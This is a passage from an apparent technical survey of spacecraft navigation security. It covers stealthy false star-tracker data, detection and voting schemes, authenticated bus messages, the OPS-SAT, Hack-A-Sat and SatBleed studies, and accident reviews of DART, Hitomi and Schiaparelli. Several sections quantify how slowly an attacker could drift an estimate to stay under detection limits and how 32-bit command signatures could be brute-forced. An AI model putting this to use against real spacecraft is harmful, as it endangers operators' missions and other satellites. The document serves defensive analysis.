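The false values in McAmis and colleagues' test changed quickly. A patient attacker could change them slowly enough to pass a check that compares each reading with the estimator's own prediction. Suppose the estimator rejects any reading more than 0.1° from the prediction, the gain is 0.05 (so each reading moves the estimate by 5% of the gap), and a reading arrives once a second. A false reading that always sits 0.1° to the right, just inside the limit, moves the estimate by:

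0.05 × 0.1° = 0.005° a second

That is 0.3° a minute, or 18° an hour. Every reading passes, because the prediction drifts along with the estimate.

Operators might see nothing wrong, because the controller keeps turning the satellite to hold the estimate at the goal. The telemetry shows the satellite almost still while the real one turns away at 18° an hour. To keep this up, the attacker has to know roughly where the estimate is, since a reading outside the limit has no effect and may raise an alarm.

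Control theorists have studied this weakness for years. *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2016) cites conditions under which the estimation error can grow without limit while the gap between readings and predictions stays small. According to *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026), early work concerned power grids, and later studies found a trade-off between an attack's damage and how easy it is to detect.

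A tighter limit slows the drift. NASA's *State-of-the-Art of Small Spacecraft Technology* (2026), a survey of parts for small satellites, gives 8 arcseconds as the best current accuracy for star trackers. A limit three times as large, 24 arcseconds, would reduce the drift from 18° to 1.2° an hour. The limit would have to be wider if the predictions were less accurate than the tracker, or during a fast turn.

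Averaging the gaps can expose the attack sooner, because the false readings always fall on the same side of the prediction while genuine ones scatter on both sides. If the errors are independent and typically 8 arcseconds, the average gap over 100 genuine readings should be within about 2.4 arcseconds of zero. An attacker who stayed within that limit could cause a drift of only 0.12° an hour. Real errors are rarely independent, so this figure is optimistic.

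### Sensors that could contradict the drift

The NASA survey gives a stability of 0.15° an hour for the best gyroscopes on small satellites, so a false drift of 18° an hour would be 120 times larger than the gyroscope's own. Cheap gyroscopes drift much faster and would be less useful for detecting it.

Even a good gyroscope may fail to stop the attack. *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), recommends that an estimator also calculate the slowly changing errors, or biases, of its sensors. If the star tracker and the gyroscope steadily disagree, the estimator could attribute the difference to a gyroscope bias of 18° an hour and subtract it. The false tracker data would then corrupt the gyroscope readings that should have exposed the attack. Capping the estimated bias would help, as long as the cap reflects how the gyroscope really behaves.

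A sun sensor accurate to 0.1° could reveal a drift of 18° per hour within about a minute, when the error reached 0.3°. But it would miss a drift about the line to the Sun, and a drift about any axis would reach 9° during half an hour in the Earth's shadow.

The satellite's images may also reveal the attack. From an altitude of 500 km, a camera pointing 1° off vertical photographs a spot almost 9 km from its target, and a satellite drifting at 18° an hour would reach that error in just over three minutes. Engineers on the ground could notice it by comparing the images with a map. Power readings would be less useful for detecting the attack, because solar panels tilted 18° away from the Sun still receive 95% of the light.

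### Several trackers and one estimate

Adding honest star trackers to the drift example changes the result completely. The hostile tracker still pushes the estimate by 0.005° a second, but each honest tracker pulls it back by 0.05 times the error. With two honest trackers, the forces balance when:

0.05 × 0.1° = 2 × 0.05 × error

The drift therefore stops at an error of 0.05°. This would spoil precise observations, but it is far better than 18° an hour.

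If two of the three trackers are hostile, the error would have to reach 0.2° for the single honest tracker to balance them. But once the error passes 0.1°, the honest tracker's readings fall outside the acceptance limit, so the estimator rejects them and the drift continues unopposed.

Carpenter and D'Souza advise designers to let operators choose which types of measurement the estimator uses and override its automatic rejections. These controls are useful after an attack of this kind, when the rejected readings are the true ones, but only if someone on the ground has recognised which tracker is correct.

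### Averages and medians

A designer can also combine the trackers' readings before they reach the estimator. Suppose two honest trackers report angles of 10.00° and 10.02°, while a hostile one reports 40°. The average is about 20°, which is roughly 10° too high. The median, or middle value, is 10.02°, and it would stay the same even if the hostile tracker reported 400°.

The hostile tracker can still influence the median slightly. If it always reports a high value, the median becomes the higher of the two honest readings. For trackers accurate to 8 arcseconds, the average error is about 4.5 arcseconds. This error does not build up over time because the honest readings still follow the real stars.

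Medians are somewhat noisier than averages when no tracker is hostile. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which applies the same statistics to monitoring software, gives the median's variance for large groups as π/2 times that of the average. The penalty is smaller for three trackers, where the typical error rises by about 16%, from 4.6 to 5.4 arcseconds. That seems a small loss of accuracy in exchange for resisting one hostile tracker, though the median of three-dimensional orientations must be calculated carefully because the four numbers in a quaternion do not vary independently.

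With three trackers, McAmis and colleagues' false-value attack would probably have failed if the emulated satellite had used the median of their readings, provided that the limit checker did not switch off the uncompromised trackers.

### Redundancy built for faults

Taking the median of three sensors protects against one bad sensor but fails when two bad sensors agree. The Space Shuttle's designers faced this problem even without an attacker. *Evolution of Shuttle Avionics Redundancy Management/Fault Tolerance*, by Boykin, Thibodeau and Schneider, explains that the flight software originally took the middle value from three sensors and kept a fourth in reserve. A sensor that failed by reading zero could go unnoticed, because a stable Shuttle was barely rotating and zero was often nearly correct.

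If a second sensor then failed in the same way, the middle value was always zero. When the Shuttle began to rotate, the only working sensor's reading differed from the other two, so the software marked it as faulty. The software then switched to the healthy fourth sensor and rejected that as well. Simulations showed that the vehicle could become unstable during launch or re-entry.

The Shuttle team considered two such failures extremely unlikely within one short flight. That reasoning assumes failures are independent, but in an attack they may not be. Three identical trackers from one supplier may all contain the same hostile code and give the same false answer at the same moment, and the software would find no disagreement among them.

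Buying trackers from different suppliers makes this less likely. McAmis and colleagues call it an important step but not enough, because a single hostile tracker could still carry out the attacks in their study. Taking the median of the readings would greatly reduce the effect of one hostile tracker, so different suppliers and a better way of combining readings are worth more together than separately. Using different models requires extra engineering, since each needs its own software, tests and spare parts.

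Redundancy also complicates software and adds weight and cost. Boykin and colleagues suggest that five independent sets of equipment might have been simpler overall than the complicated software the Shuttle needed to manage three or four, but five sets would have been too heavy and expensive. Small satellites have much less room for spare equipment, and many carry only one star tracker.

Voting also fails if the software cannot tell which tracker sent each reading. On an unprotected bus, an implant like the one Vanlyssel and colleagues built could send readings under the names of two trackers and outvote the third.

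### Authenticated messages and isolation

NASA is developing a way to establish where a message came from. *AerLock* (Singh, Pollack and Schoening, 2026) describes a library for cFS that lets the sending application seal each message cryptographically and the receiving application verify the seal. If the check fails, the receiver drops the message and reports a security event. The first version protects messages within one satellite. The team planned to add protection between satellites in fiscal year 2026 and a full key and policy management system in 2027.

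Singh and colleagues explain why engineers cannot simply add ordinary encryption software. An attitude control loop needs each reading on time, so the cryptographic check must finish within a known time limit. The keys must also survive reboots and lost contacts, and a stolen key should not expose the whole satellite or constellation.

Authenticating messages would stop a hostile component from posing as another, as long as it could not obtain the other component's key. In cFS, applications share memory, so a hostile one might be able to read that key. Authentication therefore also requires isolating the applications' memory from one another.

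The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) spent 2025 testing isolation with seL4, a small operating-system kernel that has been formally proved correct. SwRI divided cFS into separate compartments for GNC, command handling and the payload. It reports lower processor use and little added delay. However, each compartment needed its own memory and virtual processor, so a satellite with little memory may have room for only a few.

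MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force Research Laboratory have gone further and built new flight software on seL4. AFCEA, a defence technology association, says it includes functions for recovering from an attack and a data bus that enforces security rules. According to the seL4 Summit programme (2026), the software provides security without sacrificing performance. Missions with years of existing cFS code would still have to pay to move it. In its SPARTA catalogue, the Aerospace Corporation recommends a similar arrangement, in which the satellite blocks any information flow that its security policy does not expressly allow.

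Authentication would not have stopped McAmis and colleagues' hostile tracker, because it sent messages under its own name and would have had a valid key for its false readings. Independent sensors and medians protect against a genuine component that gives false readings. A satellite that also faces impostors needs authentication as well.

### Checking the component itself

In attestation, a component sends the flight computer a signed fingerprint of the program it is running, and the flight computer compares it with an approved fingerprint. This can reveal that someone altered a star tracker's software during shipping or after launch, but not that the supplier included hostile code from the start, because the approved fingerprint would have been taken from software that already contained it.

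To catch that, the buyer would need the source code or a record of who wrote and built each part of the program. Vanlyssel and colleagues recommend keeping such records, along with attestation and authenticated messages, but warn that all of these use processing power, electricity or staff time. A large operator that buys thousands of identical trackers can spread the cost of a thorough inspection across them, but a university team that buys one probably cannot persuade the supplier to share its source code.

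### A safe mode that ignores the suspect

Once a satellite detects a problem, it has to keep its batteries charged without relying on the component that may be sending false data. Rough pointing is enough for that, and *SatBleed* (2026), a study of satellite communication modules, notes that satellites already get it from sun sensors and the Earth's magnetic field. A safe mode could therefore leave the star tracker switched off.

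A safe mode that leaves out the tracker is still vulnerable if it uses numbers that the tracker has already corrupted. For example, a gyroscope correction inherited from the main estimator might contain the false bias from a slow drift. *Flight Experience and Lessons Learned from BioSentinel*, by Fusco, Stevenson and Nakamura, describes a small deep-space craft whose Sun-pointing safe controller estimates the gyroscope bias for itself. This separation was not designed to counter an attacker, but it would be useful against one.

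In later tests by Vanlyssel and colleagues, a hostile application survived a restart because cFS reloaded it automatically and preserved its stored data. They recommend restarting from a trusted copy of both the software and the saved settings. A satellite would need protected memory for that copy, and operators would have to keep it up to date.

If one odd reading could trigger safe mode, a hostile component could keep the satellite out of service without ever turning it the wrong way. Vanlyssel and colleagues therefore suggest using several subsystems to confirm a problem before entering safe mode. If another component on the bus is sending false data under the star tracker's name, switching off the star tracker removes a working sensor and leaves the hostile component running.

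## Tests on real satellites and satellite hardware

In 2023 researchers from Thales, a French defence and aerospace company, got a hostile program onto OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite, and used it to turn the spacecraft. Emulators can show what such a program would do to a satellite, but not whether an attacker could install it on a real one and make it work. Other teams have attacked a satellite built for hacking contests or searched for flaws in the software and radios used in orbit.

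### The OPS-SAT demonstration

OPS-SAT was a satellite, 30 cm high, on which outside teams could test software too risky for ordinary missions. According to ESA's *OPS-SAT*, the satellite's experimental computer was ten times more powerful than that of any other ESA spacecraft at the time.

ESA (2023) reports that the Thales team uploaded software that looked harmless but introduced a vulnerability. They later used it to enter the satellite's control layer, which was normally off limits to experimenters. From there they replaced a picture from the satellite's camera and rotated the satellite away from its proper direction. ESA's controllers then restored the earlier software and recovered the satellite.

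Space ISAC's *Analysis of Thales' Successful Compromise of ESA OPS-SAT Experiment* (2023) traces the break-in to a deserialisation flaw in the framework that ran experimenters' applications. (Space ISAC is an industry group that shares threat information.) Deserialisation turns stored or transmitted data back into objects that a program can use. If the program doesn't check the data adequately, an attacker can supply data that makes it run unauthorised instructions.

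ESA helped the team by telling them how the satellite worked and letting them practise on an identical copy at its mission control centre. OPS-SAT was also the only ESA satellite on which outsiders could run their own software. ESA knew in advance what the team would do, supervised the tests and kept control throughout. The whole attack took place in the satellite's temporary memory, which ESA reset afterwards. ESA reports no damage and says the method no longer works.

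The team had permission to upload software, which most outsiders lack, so it avoided one of the hardest parts of a real attack, getting code on board. The practice copy and the technical details also made success more likely. The team stayed within temporary memory, which limited the possible harm but did not make the break-in any easier. A hostile team would have had no reason to avoid permanent storage.

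### What "control" meant

Thales (2023) announced that it had seized control of the OPS-SAT satellite, and journalists repeated the claim. Savage wrote in *Thales seizes control of satellite in cyber-security exercise* that the company could "directly control" the satellite. Cyber Daily's *Security specialists successfully hack ESA satellite test bench* (2023) was more restrained, mentioning control of the imaging systems. The table compares the main claims with ESA's account.

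| Published claim | ESA's account |
|---|---|
| The team seized control of the satellite (Thales) | The team reached the control layer, but ESA kept control throughout. Thales's release also says that ESA kept its access. |
| The team took control of the system managing satellite positioning, attitude control and the camera (Thales) | The team changed the attitude and replaced an image. ESA does not mention the positioning receiver. |
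| The team took control of the "altitude control system" (Savage) | The satellite turned. ESA reports no change of orbit, and Thales's release says "attitude". |
| The team hid its activities from ESA (Thales) | The team gained access covertly, but ESA knew about the attack beforehand. |
| Flaws in the operating system allowed disruption of the flight software (Space ISAC) | ESA restored the software to an earlier, safe state and reports no damage. |

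OPS-SAT had a main flight computer and a separate experimental computer with its own connection to equipment for precise pointing. Thales says its team took over the system that managed the payload's equipment, and that description fits the experimental computer. The team therefore probably turned the satellite without taking over the main computer, which would explain how ESA could remain in control.

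The team's claim that it hid its activity is hard to judge. The team may well have kept its activity out of the usual logs, but ESA's operators did not expect an intruder and were not looking for one. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how long a real intruder would go unnoticed.

The team turned OPS-SAT as an operator could, without having to falsify its attitude readings. Its sensors could therefore still have measured the true direction, and its telemetry could have shown the change. In the emulator experiments, by contrast, the hostile star tracker gave the satellite false readings. ESA does not say how far OPS-SAT turned or for how long, so the effects of the two attacks are hard to compare.

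### Hackers and the Moonlighter satellite

In August 2023 five teams attacked a satellite in orbit during the final of Hack-A-Sat 4, a contest sponsored by the US Space Force and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Aerospace Corporation had built the satellite, Moonlighter, as a target for hackers. It was the size of three 10 cm cubes in a row. More than 700 teams had competed in the qualifying round, according to Hack-A-Sat's *FAQ* (2023).

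Hack-A-Sat is a "capture the flag" contest, in which teams score points by finding pieces of text hidden in deliberately vulnerable systems. Breaking Defense's *Italian team wins Space Force's first on-orbit Hack-A-Sat contest* (2023) reports that the final had seven challenges in orbit and two on the ground. In one, teams had to make the Moonlighter satellite photograph a place on the ground and send back the picture. In another, they had to bypass its restrictions on photographing certain places.

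No team managed to point the Moonlighter satellite at a specific target and photograph it, an Aerospace Corporation engineer told Payload (*Moonlighter's Second Act To Test Cyber Tech In Orbit*). All five teams did operate on the satellite, and another challenge required them to break in and reach locked scripts. The Italian team mHACKeroni scored the most points in the contest and won $50,000.

Aiming a satellite's camera is difficult even for a team authorized to control it. Moonlighter was deployed from the International Space Station, about 400 km up. At that height, the direction to a point directly below changes by about 1° a second, so a picture taken ten seconds late requires the camera to point about 10° away from the planned direction. The team also has to calculate the rotation correctly before sending the command, because it has no live picture to steer by.

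The teams had few chances to correct mistakes. Kratos (2023) reports that they shared a handful of contact windows, and that the organisers learned the times only about a week before the contest. Teams submitted their commands for review well before each window, and the organisers operated the satellite themselves to keep it working. A real attacker could wait months for a good opportunity and would not have to submit commands for review, but would have to deliver them to the satellite without the organisers' help.

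Earlier Hack-A-Sat finals relied mainly on simulated satellites. In the third contest, each team operated and defended its own simulated satellite while attacking the others. Freethink's *DEF CON hackers compete to hijack a satellite in orbit* describes an earlier final in which six of eight teams solved a challenge meant for a real satellite, but only one team's solution went to orbit. The other five solutions were presumably checked on the ground, where tests are easier to pass than on a moving spacecraft.

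### Flaws in satellite firmware

Moonlighter's designers put flaws in it on purpose. Researchers who want to check ordinary satellites for flaws need the firmware, the software stored in a device's own memory, but developers rarely share it. Johannes Willbold and colleagues persuaded the developers of three satellites to share theirs. Their study, *Space Odyssey*, found 13 vulnerabilities, with some in every satellite (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023).

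One of the flaws was in OPS-SAT's attitude control software. A command let the sender name a log file, and the software copied that name into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. An overlong name could overwrite neighbouring memory and make the computer run the sender's code. Anyone with a suitable ground station could have sent the command, because the developers had left encryption and authentication switched off on one of the satellite's radios. Willbold and colleagues cite a working ground station that cost less than $10,000.

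Unlike the Thales team's attack, this one required no permission to run software on the satellite, and it reached the main flight computer. But Willbold and colleagues tested it only in an emulator, which they had to build because none existed for that processor. They left out the parts that act on the physical world, so they took over the emulated computer but did not show a satellite turning.

The second satellite Willbold and colleagues studied, Estonia's ESTCube-1, accepted commands from anyone, including two that let the sender read or change any part of the computer's memory. They rebuilt the main computer in their laboratory, connected a speaker in place of one of the satellite's experiments, and made it play a sound. An attacker with that much control could presumably have commanded the attitude equipment too. ESTCube-1 had retired in 2015, but its successor was due to reuse most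 of its software.

The third satellite, the University of Stuttgart's Flying Laptop, encrypted its commands but did not authenticate them. Encryption hides a message's contents, but does not by itself prevent an attacker from recording the message and sending it again. Willbold and colleagues could study only the code for this satellite, so their evidence about it is the weakest of the three.

The ESTCube team said it would fix the problems in the next satellite. The OPS-SAT team, the Flying Laptop team and GomSpace, a Danish company that supplied some of OPS-SAT's software, acknowledged the reports but gave no further details. Repairs in orbit are slow even for a willing developer. The ESTCube team said uploading new firmware generally took several days to a week.

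Willbold and colleagues also surveyed 19 satellite professionals, who described 17 satellites. Nine had some protection against commands from outsiders and three had none. For the other five, the respondents did not know or would not say. Five respondents said their satellite relied on outsiders not knowing its message format, which gives little protection once someone studies or leaks the format. The survey is small and covers only Europe.

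A later US study suggests that such weaknesses persist, at least at universities. In *Unencrypted Flying Objects*, McAmis, Haas and colleagues audited code from three student satellite projects and found flaws in all three that an attacker on the ground could exploit.

### A radio used on dozens of missions

A flaw in a mass-produced part can affect more satellites than a flaw in custom software, which may be used on only one. *SatBleed*, published in May 2026, examines radio modules made by GomSpace, EnduroSat and the Libre Space Foundation. These modules receive the operator's commands, and on some small satellites no other part checks who sent them.

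The most serious flaw arises because GomSpace uses the same module in satellites and in ground stations. The ground version answers some requests that only a satellite should receive. An attacker who imitates the satellite can therefore request the key that authenticates commands, and the ground station sends it. *SatBleed* confirmed this on isolated laboratory equipment, without contacting any working satellite.

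To estimate how many missions were at risk, the team studied satellite broadcasts recorded by a worldwide network of ground stations. They judged 28 of the 64 active missions that appeared to use the module plausibly vulnerable. Twelve of the 28 sent broadcasts without a signature that the ground station could check, and the other 16 often switched between signed and unsigned broadcasts. An operator whose station accepts unsigned messages cannot easily reject an imitation.

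The team calls 28 a lower bound because they left out missions whose encrypted or compressed broadcasts they could not assess. But their count assumes that operators use GomSpace's own ground equipment with firmware like the version available in April 2025. Missions with different equipment might be safe, so the true number could also be lower than 28. The paper's abstract describes the 28 missions as open to "hostile takeover", a stronger claim than the recordings can support.

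The team also found that GomSpace's signatures are only 32 bits long, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities. They estimate an attacker could try them all in less than ten hours at 50 megabits per second. The module they studied is far too slow for that, but faster radios use the same signatures. A pass lasts about ten minutes, so ten hours of transmission would take about 60 passes. If a constellation shared one key, the attacker could spread the guesses across many satellites and finish much sooner.

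The flaws in the other makers' modules are less useful to an attacker. The Libre Space Foundation's module attaches the same secret to every command, so an eavesdropper who captured one command could forge others. But it accepts only signed software updates, which makes it harder for the attacker to keep control. EnduroSat's module accepts unsigned updates, but the attacker would first need access to the satellite's internal wiring, for instance through another customer's equipment on board.

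### From the radio to the reaction wheels

*SatBleed* names attitude control as an attractive target, because turning a satellite can blind its instruments or damage the satellite. The paper does not test such an attack. Many small satellites treat every command the radio accepts as genuine, so an attacker with a stolen key could order a turn directly. On a satellite with a second layer of encryption behind the radio, the attacker might be able to cut off communications but not command the reaction wheels.

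The team therefore recommends that the device carrying out a command check the signature itself. For example, a thruster controller could accept each signed command only once, or only within a set period. A compromised radio or flight computer could then not forge burn commands or replay old ones. But a burn requested by navigation software acting on false data would still carry a valid signature.

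GomSpace and EnduroSat acknowledged the flaws and confirmed that some of them affect other modules they sell. Both companies plan to fix the flaws in their next generation of modules, and GomSpace also plans fixes for some current models. These plans don't guarantee repairs to satellites already in orbit. Updating a radio is especially risky because a mistake can cut off the only way to correct it.

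CYSAT's *NEWS* recently reported that a reaction wheel made by CubeSpace, a part even closer to GNC, checked its firmware without a cryptographic signature. Simpler checks can catch accidental errors, but an attacker who alters the firmware can often adjust the check value to match. The attacker would still need to deliver the altered firmware to the wheel, for example through the supplier or another component on the same satellite.

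### No orbital test against a learned system

Nobody appears to have tested an adversarial perturbation against a learned component in orbit. The Thales team came closest by replacing a camera image on board OPS-SAT, but no neural network was using that image to steer. The Jason-1 docking study and the Mars landing study assumed this kind of access to images.

There have also been few systems to attack. The learned controllers that flew on InnoCube and Astrobee did not interpret camera images themselves. A satellite that accepts outside software, as OPS-SAT did, would suit a first test. Researchers could run a pose-estimation network on board, alter its input images in memory, and record the manoeuvres that a guidance program commanded without letting the satellite carry them out.

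## Accidents caused by wrong estimates of position or orientation

Researchers who test attacks on working satellites stop before causing damage, so the best evidence of the harm a false estimate can do comes from accidents. In three accidents, none involving an attacker, a spacecraft's software calculated a wrong position or orientation and acted on it. One spacecraft collided with its target, one broke up in orbit and one crashed on Mars.

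### DART: a collision at walking pace

On 15 April 2005 NASA launched the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART), a $110 million mission unrelated to the later asteroid probe of the same name. DART had 24 hours to approach an older satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre close to it. DART could not receive commands because the aim was to demonstrate full autonomy.

NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the collision to a small velocity error. At long range, DART navigated with GPS receivers on both craft. Whenever its estimated and measured positions differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the main receiver's readings. That receiver's velocity was always wrong by about 0.6 m/s, which adds up to 108 m in three minutes if uncorrected. The position readings should have corrected it, but engineers had lowered the estimator's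 gain shortly before launch, which gave those readings too little weight. About every three minutes, the positions again differed too much, and the software restarted with the same velocity error.

The fault was already known, but nobody had fixed it, and most of the team thought the software never used that reading. Their simulator assumed a perfect receiver, so the tests before launch did not reveal the problem. The software was also required to tolerate velocity errors of up to 2 m/s, more than three times the actual error.

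The false estimates made DART's thrusters fire far more often than planned and caused the craft to miss a waypoint 200 m behind MUBLCOM. DART had to pass within 6.3 m of the waypoint to switch on its laser distance measurements, and it passed less than 2 m outside that range. Its laser sensor continued to measure the direction of MUBLCOM accurately, so DART steered straight at the satellite without an accurate estimate of the distance.

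DART's collision-avoidance function, meant as the last safeguard, activated 83 seconds before impact but used the same navigation data as the guidance system. At impact, the software calculated that DART was 130 m from MUBLCOM and retreating at 0.3 m/s, when it was actually approaching at 1.5 m/s.

MUBLCOM survived without significant damage. The impact pushed it into a higher orbit and triggered an automatic restart, after which it worked again. DART met none of its 14 requirements for close-range flight.

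### How much error a docking can absorb

Docking requires much greater precision than flying nearby. NASA's *International Docking System Standard (IDSS) Interface Definition Document (IDD)* (2022) recommends that docking mechanisms be able to catch a craft up to 0.10 m off centre and 4° out of alignment. It also recommends a closing speed of 0.05 to 0.10 m/s and a sideways speed of no more than 0.04 m/s. DART hit MUBLCOM at 15 times the highest recommended closing speed, which means 225 times the kinetic energy for the same mass.

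An error in the direction of the target shifts the point at which the chaser aims:

sideways error = distance × tan(angular error)

| Distance to target | Shift caused by a 1° error | Angular error that causes a 0.10 m shift |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.05 m | 0.10° |
| 10 m | 0.17 m | 0.57° |
| 5.7 m | 0.10 m | 1.0° |
| 1 m | 0.02 m | 5.7° |

At 10 m from the target, a 1° error shifts the aim point by about 0.17 m, which is more than the docking tolerance. But if the chaser keeps measuring and correcting its path, the shift shrinks as it gets closer, so a constant 1° error would be fairly harmless unless the chaser coasted the last 10 m without corrections. To keep the aim point 0.17 m off centre, an attacker would have to increase the error from 1° at 10 m to almost 10° at 1 m, which would be much easier to detect.

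The error from a false position does not shrink with distance in this way. Even without an attack, the Jason-1 docking network's mean position error in simulation was nearly five times the sideways tolerance. The network might be more accurate at closer range than in those tests, but a craft would need a more precise sensor for the final approach.

### A speed error of one centimetre per second

Early in a rendezvous, when the two spacecraft are far apart and may wait for hours between burns, a small error in speed can matter more than an error in angle. Suppose a chaser is moving 1 cm/s faster along its orbit than its software calculates. After one 92-minute low orbit, it will be about 165 m behind its calculated position, three times the 55 m it would have gained in a straight line.

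The extra speed, Δv, puts the chaser in a slightly larger orbit. If a is the orbit's average radius, v is the orbital speed and T is the time for one orbit, the changes are:

Δa / a = 2Δv / v

ΔT / T = (3/2) × (Δa / a) = 3Δv / v

The chaser returns to its starting point late by ΔT. The target moves on by v × ΔT in that time, so the gap after one orbit is:

drift = 3 × T × Δv = 3 × 5,520 s × 0.01 m/s ≈ 166 m

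A chaser waiting 100 m ahead of its target could drift back past it within one orbit. After a day, it would be about 2.6 km out of place. A velocity error of 0.6 m/s, like the one in DART's receiver, would cause a drift of about 10 km per orbit if nothing corrected it.

Any working distance sensor would reveal a drift of 166 m, and a small burn would stop it. The error is most dangerous when the sensor's readings are missing or false, or when the estimator gives them too little weight.

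### Hitomi: stopping a rotation that did not exist

Hitomi was a Japanese X-ray observatory that cost ¥31 billion (US$286 million), according to Scientific American. It was lost on 26 March 2016, five weeks after launch. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the sequence from telemetry and simulations. (JAXA is Japan's space agency.)

Hitomi's estimator used star-tracker readings to calculate the gyroscopes' bias, the small rotation they report when the satellite is still. At about 03:22 Japanese time, Hitomi finished turning towards a new target. The Earth blocked the star tracker's view until about 04:00, and the tracker started following stars again at 04:10.

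The estimator then restarted with a high gain, which the designers had chosen so that observations could begin sooner. The high gain made the calculated bias jump, but the next star-tracker readings normally brought it back down. This time the tracker lost its stars almost immediately, probably because too few bright ones were in view. The calculated bias stayed at 21.7° an hour, although the true bias was about 0.3° an hour.

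By 04:14 the star tracker was working again and giving correct readings. But the software rejected those readings whenever they differed from the estimate by more than 1°, and the difference, growing at 21.7° an hour, reached 1° in less than three minutes. The reaction wheels therefore turned the satellite to cancel a rotation that did not exist. The resulting drift was slightly faster than the 18° an hour calculated earlier for a hostile star tracker.

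The satellite had a sun sensor that could have exposed the error, but its accurate field of view reached only 20°, while the Sun could be up to 30° off centre in normal use. The designers worried that using the sensor would interrupt observations needlessly, so the software checked the Sun's direction against its own false estimate. They had also decided against an automatic alarm for when the software kept ignoring a star tracker, and relied on operators to notice.

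Ground stations received telemetry three times over the next six hours. It showed the wrong attitude, unusual temperatures and, when the satellite was in sunlight, low power. JAXA found that the operators had not been told clearly enough how to respond when star-tracker readings were ignored, and they did not intervene. By the last contact, the Sun was about 123° from the direction the solar panels faced.

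Meanwhile, the wheels were accumulating angular momentum. Magnetic coils normally remove it, but they push in the right direction only if the attitude estimate is correct. At the last contact, the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to their limit of 120. Soon afterwards they probably exceeded it, and the satellite switched to a safe mode that used thrusters and the sun sensor.

Safe mode should have stopped the satellite's spin, but the thruster settings it used were wrong. Four weeks earlier, an operator preparing new settings had entered several negative numbers that should have been positive, and nobody had tested the result in a simulator. The thrusters made the satellite spin faster, and at about 10:37 the solar panels and an extended instrument mount broke off. The US military tracked 11 objects from the breakup.

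The false estimate put Hitomi into safe mode, where the thruster settings made it spin fast enough to break apart. The estimate could not have broken the satellite by itself. A rotation of 21.7° an hour is 0.006° a second, and the weakest part would have failed at about 90° a second, which is 15,000 times faster.

### Schiaparelli: an altitude below zero

ESA's Schiaparelli test lander reached Mars on 19 October 2016. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) summarises the official inquiry, which reconstructed the descent almost second by second.

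| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute deploys, and the lander swings violently |
| 14:46:19 | The radar altimeter switches on and works correctly |
| 14:46:46 | The software accepts the radar readings despite a failed consistency check |
| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its parachute and back shell |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 km above the ground |
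| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 m/s |

The lander's parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The lander then swung faster than its gyroscopes could measure, and they signalled that they had reached their limit. While that signal lasted, the software treated the lander as rotating steadily at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The resulting attitude estimate was wrong by about 165°, or almost upside down.

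Engineers had expected the signal to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted about one second, according to an ESA statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016). At the same rate, a 15-millisecond signal would have produced an error of only about 2.5°, and the inquiry concluded that the landing would then probably have succeeded.

The radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted that distance into an altitude:

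altitude = radar distance × cos(tilt from vertical)

The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km became an altitude of about −3.6 km. The software compared the radar data with its own estimate and correctly detected a contradiction. But the designers had assumed that only the radar could be at fault. They had also decided that the lander could not land without the radar, so after more than five seconds the software combined the radar data with the false attitude anyway.

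No check rejected a negative altitude. The radar's echoes from the ground showed that the estimated attitude was wrong, because the radar would not have received them if it had been pointing at the sky.

The false altitude also made the lander switch off its thrusters, which it was programmed to do when the sum of its potential and kinetic energy fell below a threshold. On Mars, an altitude of −3.6 km gives a potential energy of about −13,000 joules per kilogram. Even at 150 m/s, the speed at which the lander later hit the ground, kinetic energy would have added only about 11,000, so the total was still negative. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) reports that the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30.

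### Which damage is recoverable

The table ranks the main consequences of a false estimate from the least to the most serious.

| Consequence | Is it recoverable? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost pointing | Usually, once the estimate is correct again | Hitomi stopped observing its target |
| Lost power or contact | Yes, if the craft finds the Sun before its batteries run out | Hitomi's panels turned away from the Sun but it kept transmitting |
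| Wasted fuel | No, but the craft may continue with a shorter life | DART fired its thrusters too often |
| Missed docking | Usually, if enough fuel remains for another attempt | DART missed the waypoint it needed for close-range flight |
| Collision or crash | Sometimes | MUBLCOM recovered, but Schiaparelli was destroyed |
| Debris | No, until the pieces fall out of orbit | Hitomi left 11 tracked objects |

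The ranking is approximate. A long loss of power can destroy a satellite, while a missed docking may cause a delay of only a few hours. Debris comes last because it also endangers other satellites. Two pieces of Hitomi re-entered the atmosphere within a month, but the others were still in orbit when JAXA published its report.

The time available for recovery also varies. Hitomi broke up about six and a half hours after its estimate went wrong, and operators could have intervened during three contacts. Schiaparelli hit the ground about two minutes after its parachute opened, which was too soon for operators on Earth to intervene.

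### What an attacker would still have to do

These accidents show that a false estimate can lead to serious damage on real spacecraft, but they are not evidence that an attacker could create one. An outsider could not have made Schiaparelli swing under its parachute, and DART's false velocity came from its own receiver. An attacker would have to produce a similar error through a sensor, a radio signal or compromised software.

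Each accident also required several faults at once. NASA concluded that removing any one of the immediate causes would have prevented the DART mishap. An attacker trying to repeat Hitomi's break-up would have needed to know about the estimator's high gain, the unused sun sensor and the incorrect thruster settings. Even the satellite's operators did not know the thruster settings were wrong. An insider or someone with stolen design documents would have a better chance of finding such a combination.

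In other ways, accidents may understate the danger. Hitomi's problem began with missing star-tracker readings, so an attacker might have caused it by briefly blinding the tracker at the wrong moment, without imitating stars. DART's velocity error was within the limits its software was supposed to tolerate. Hitomi's telemetry showed that something was wrong, but a hostile component could send false reports that all was well, as one did in the emulated satellite.

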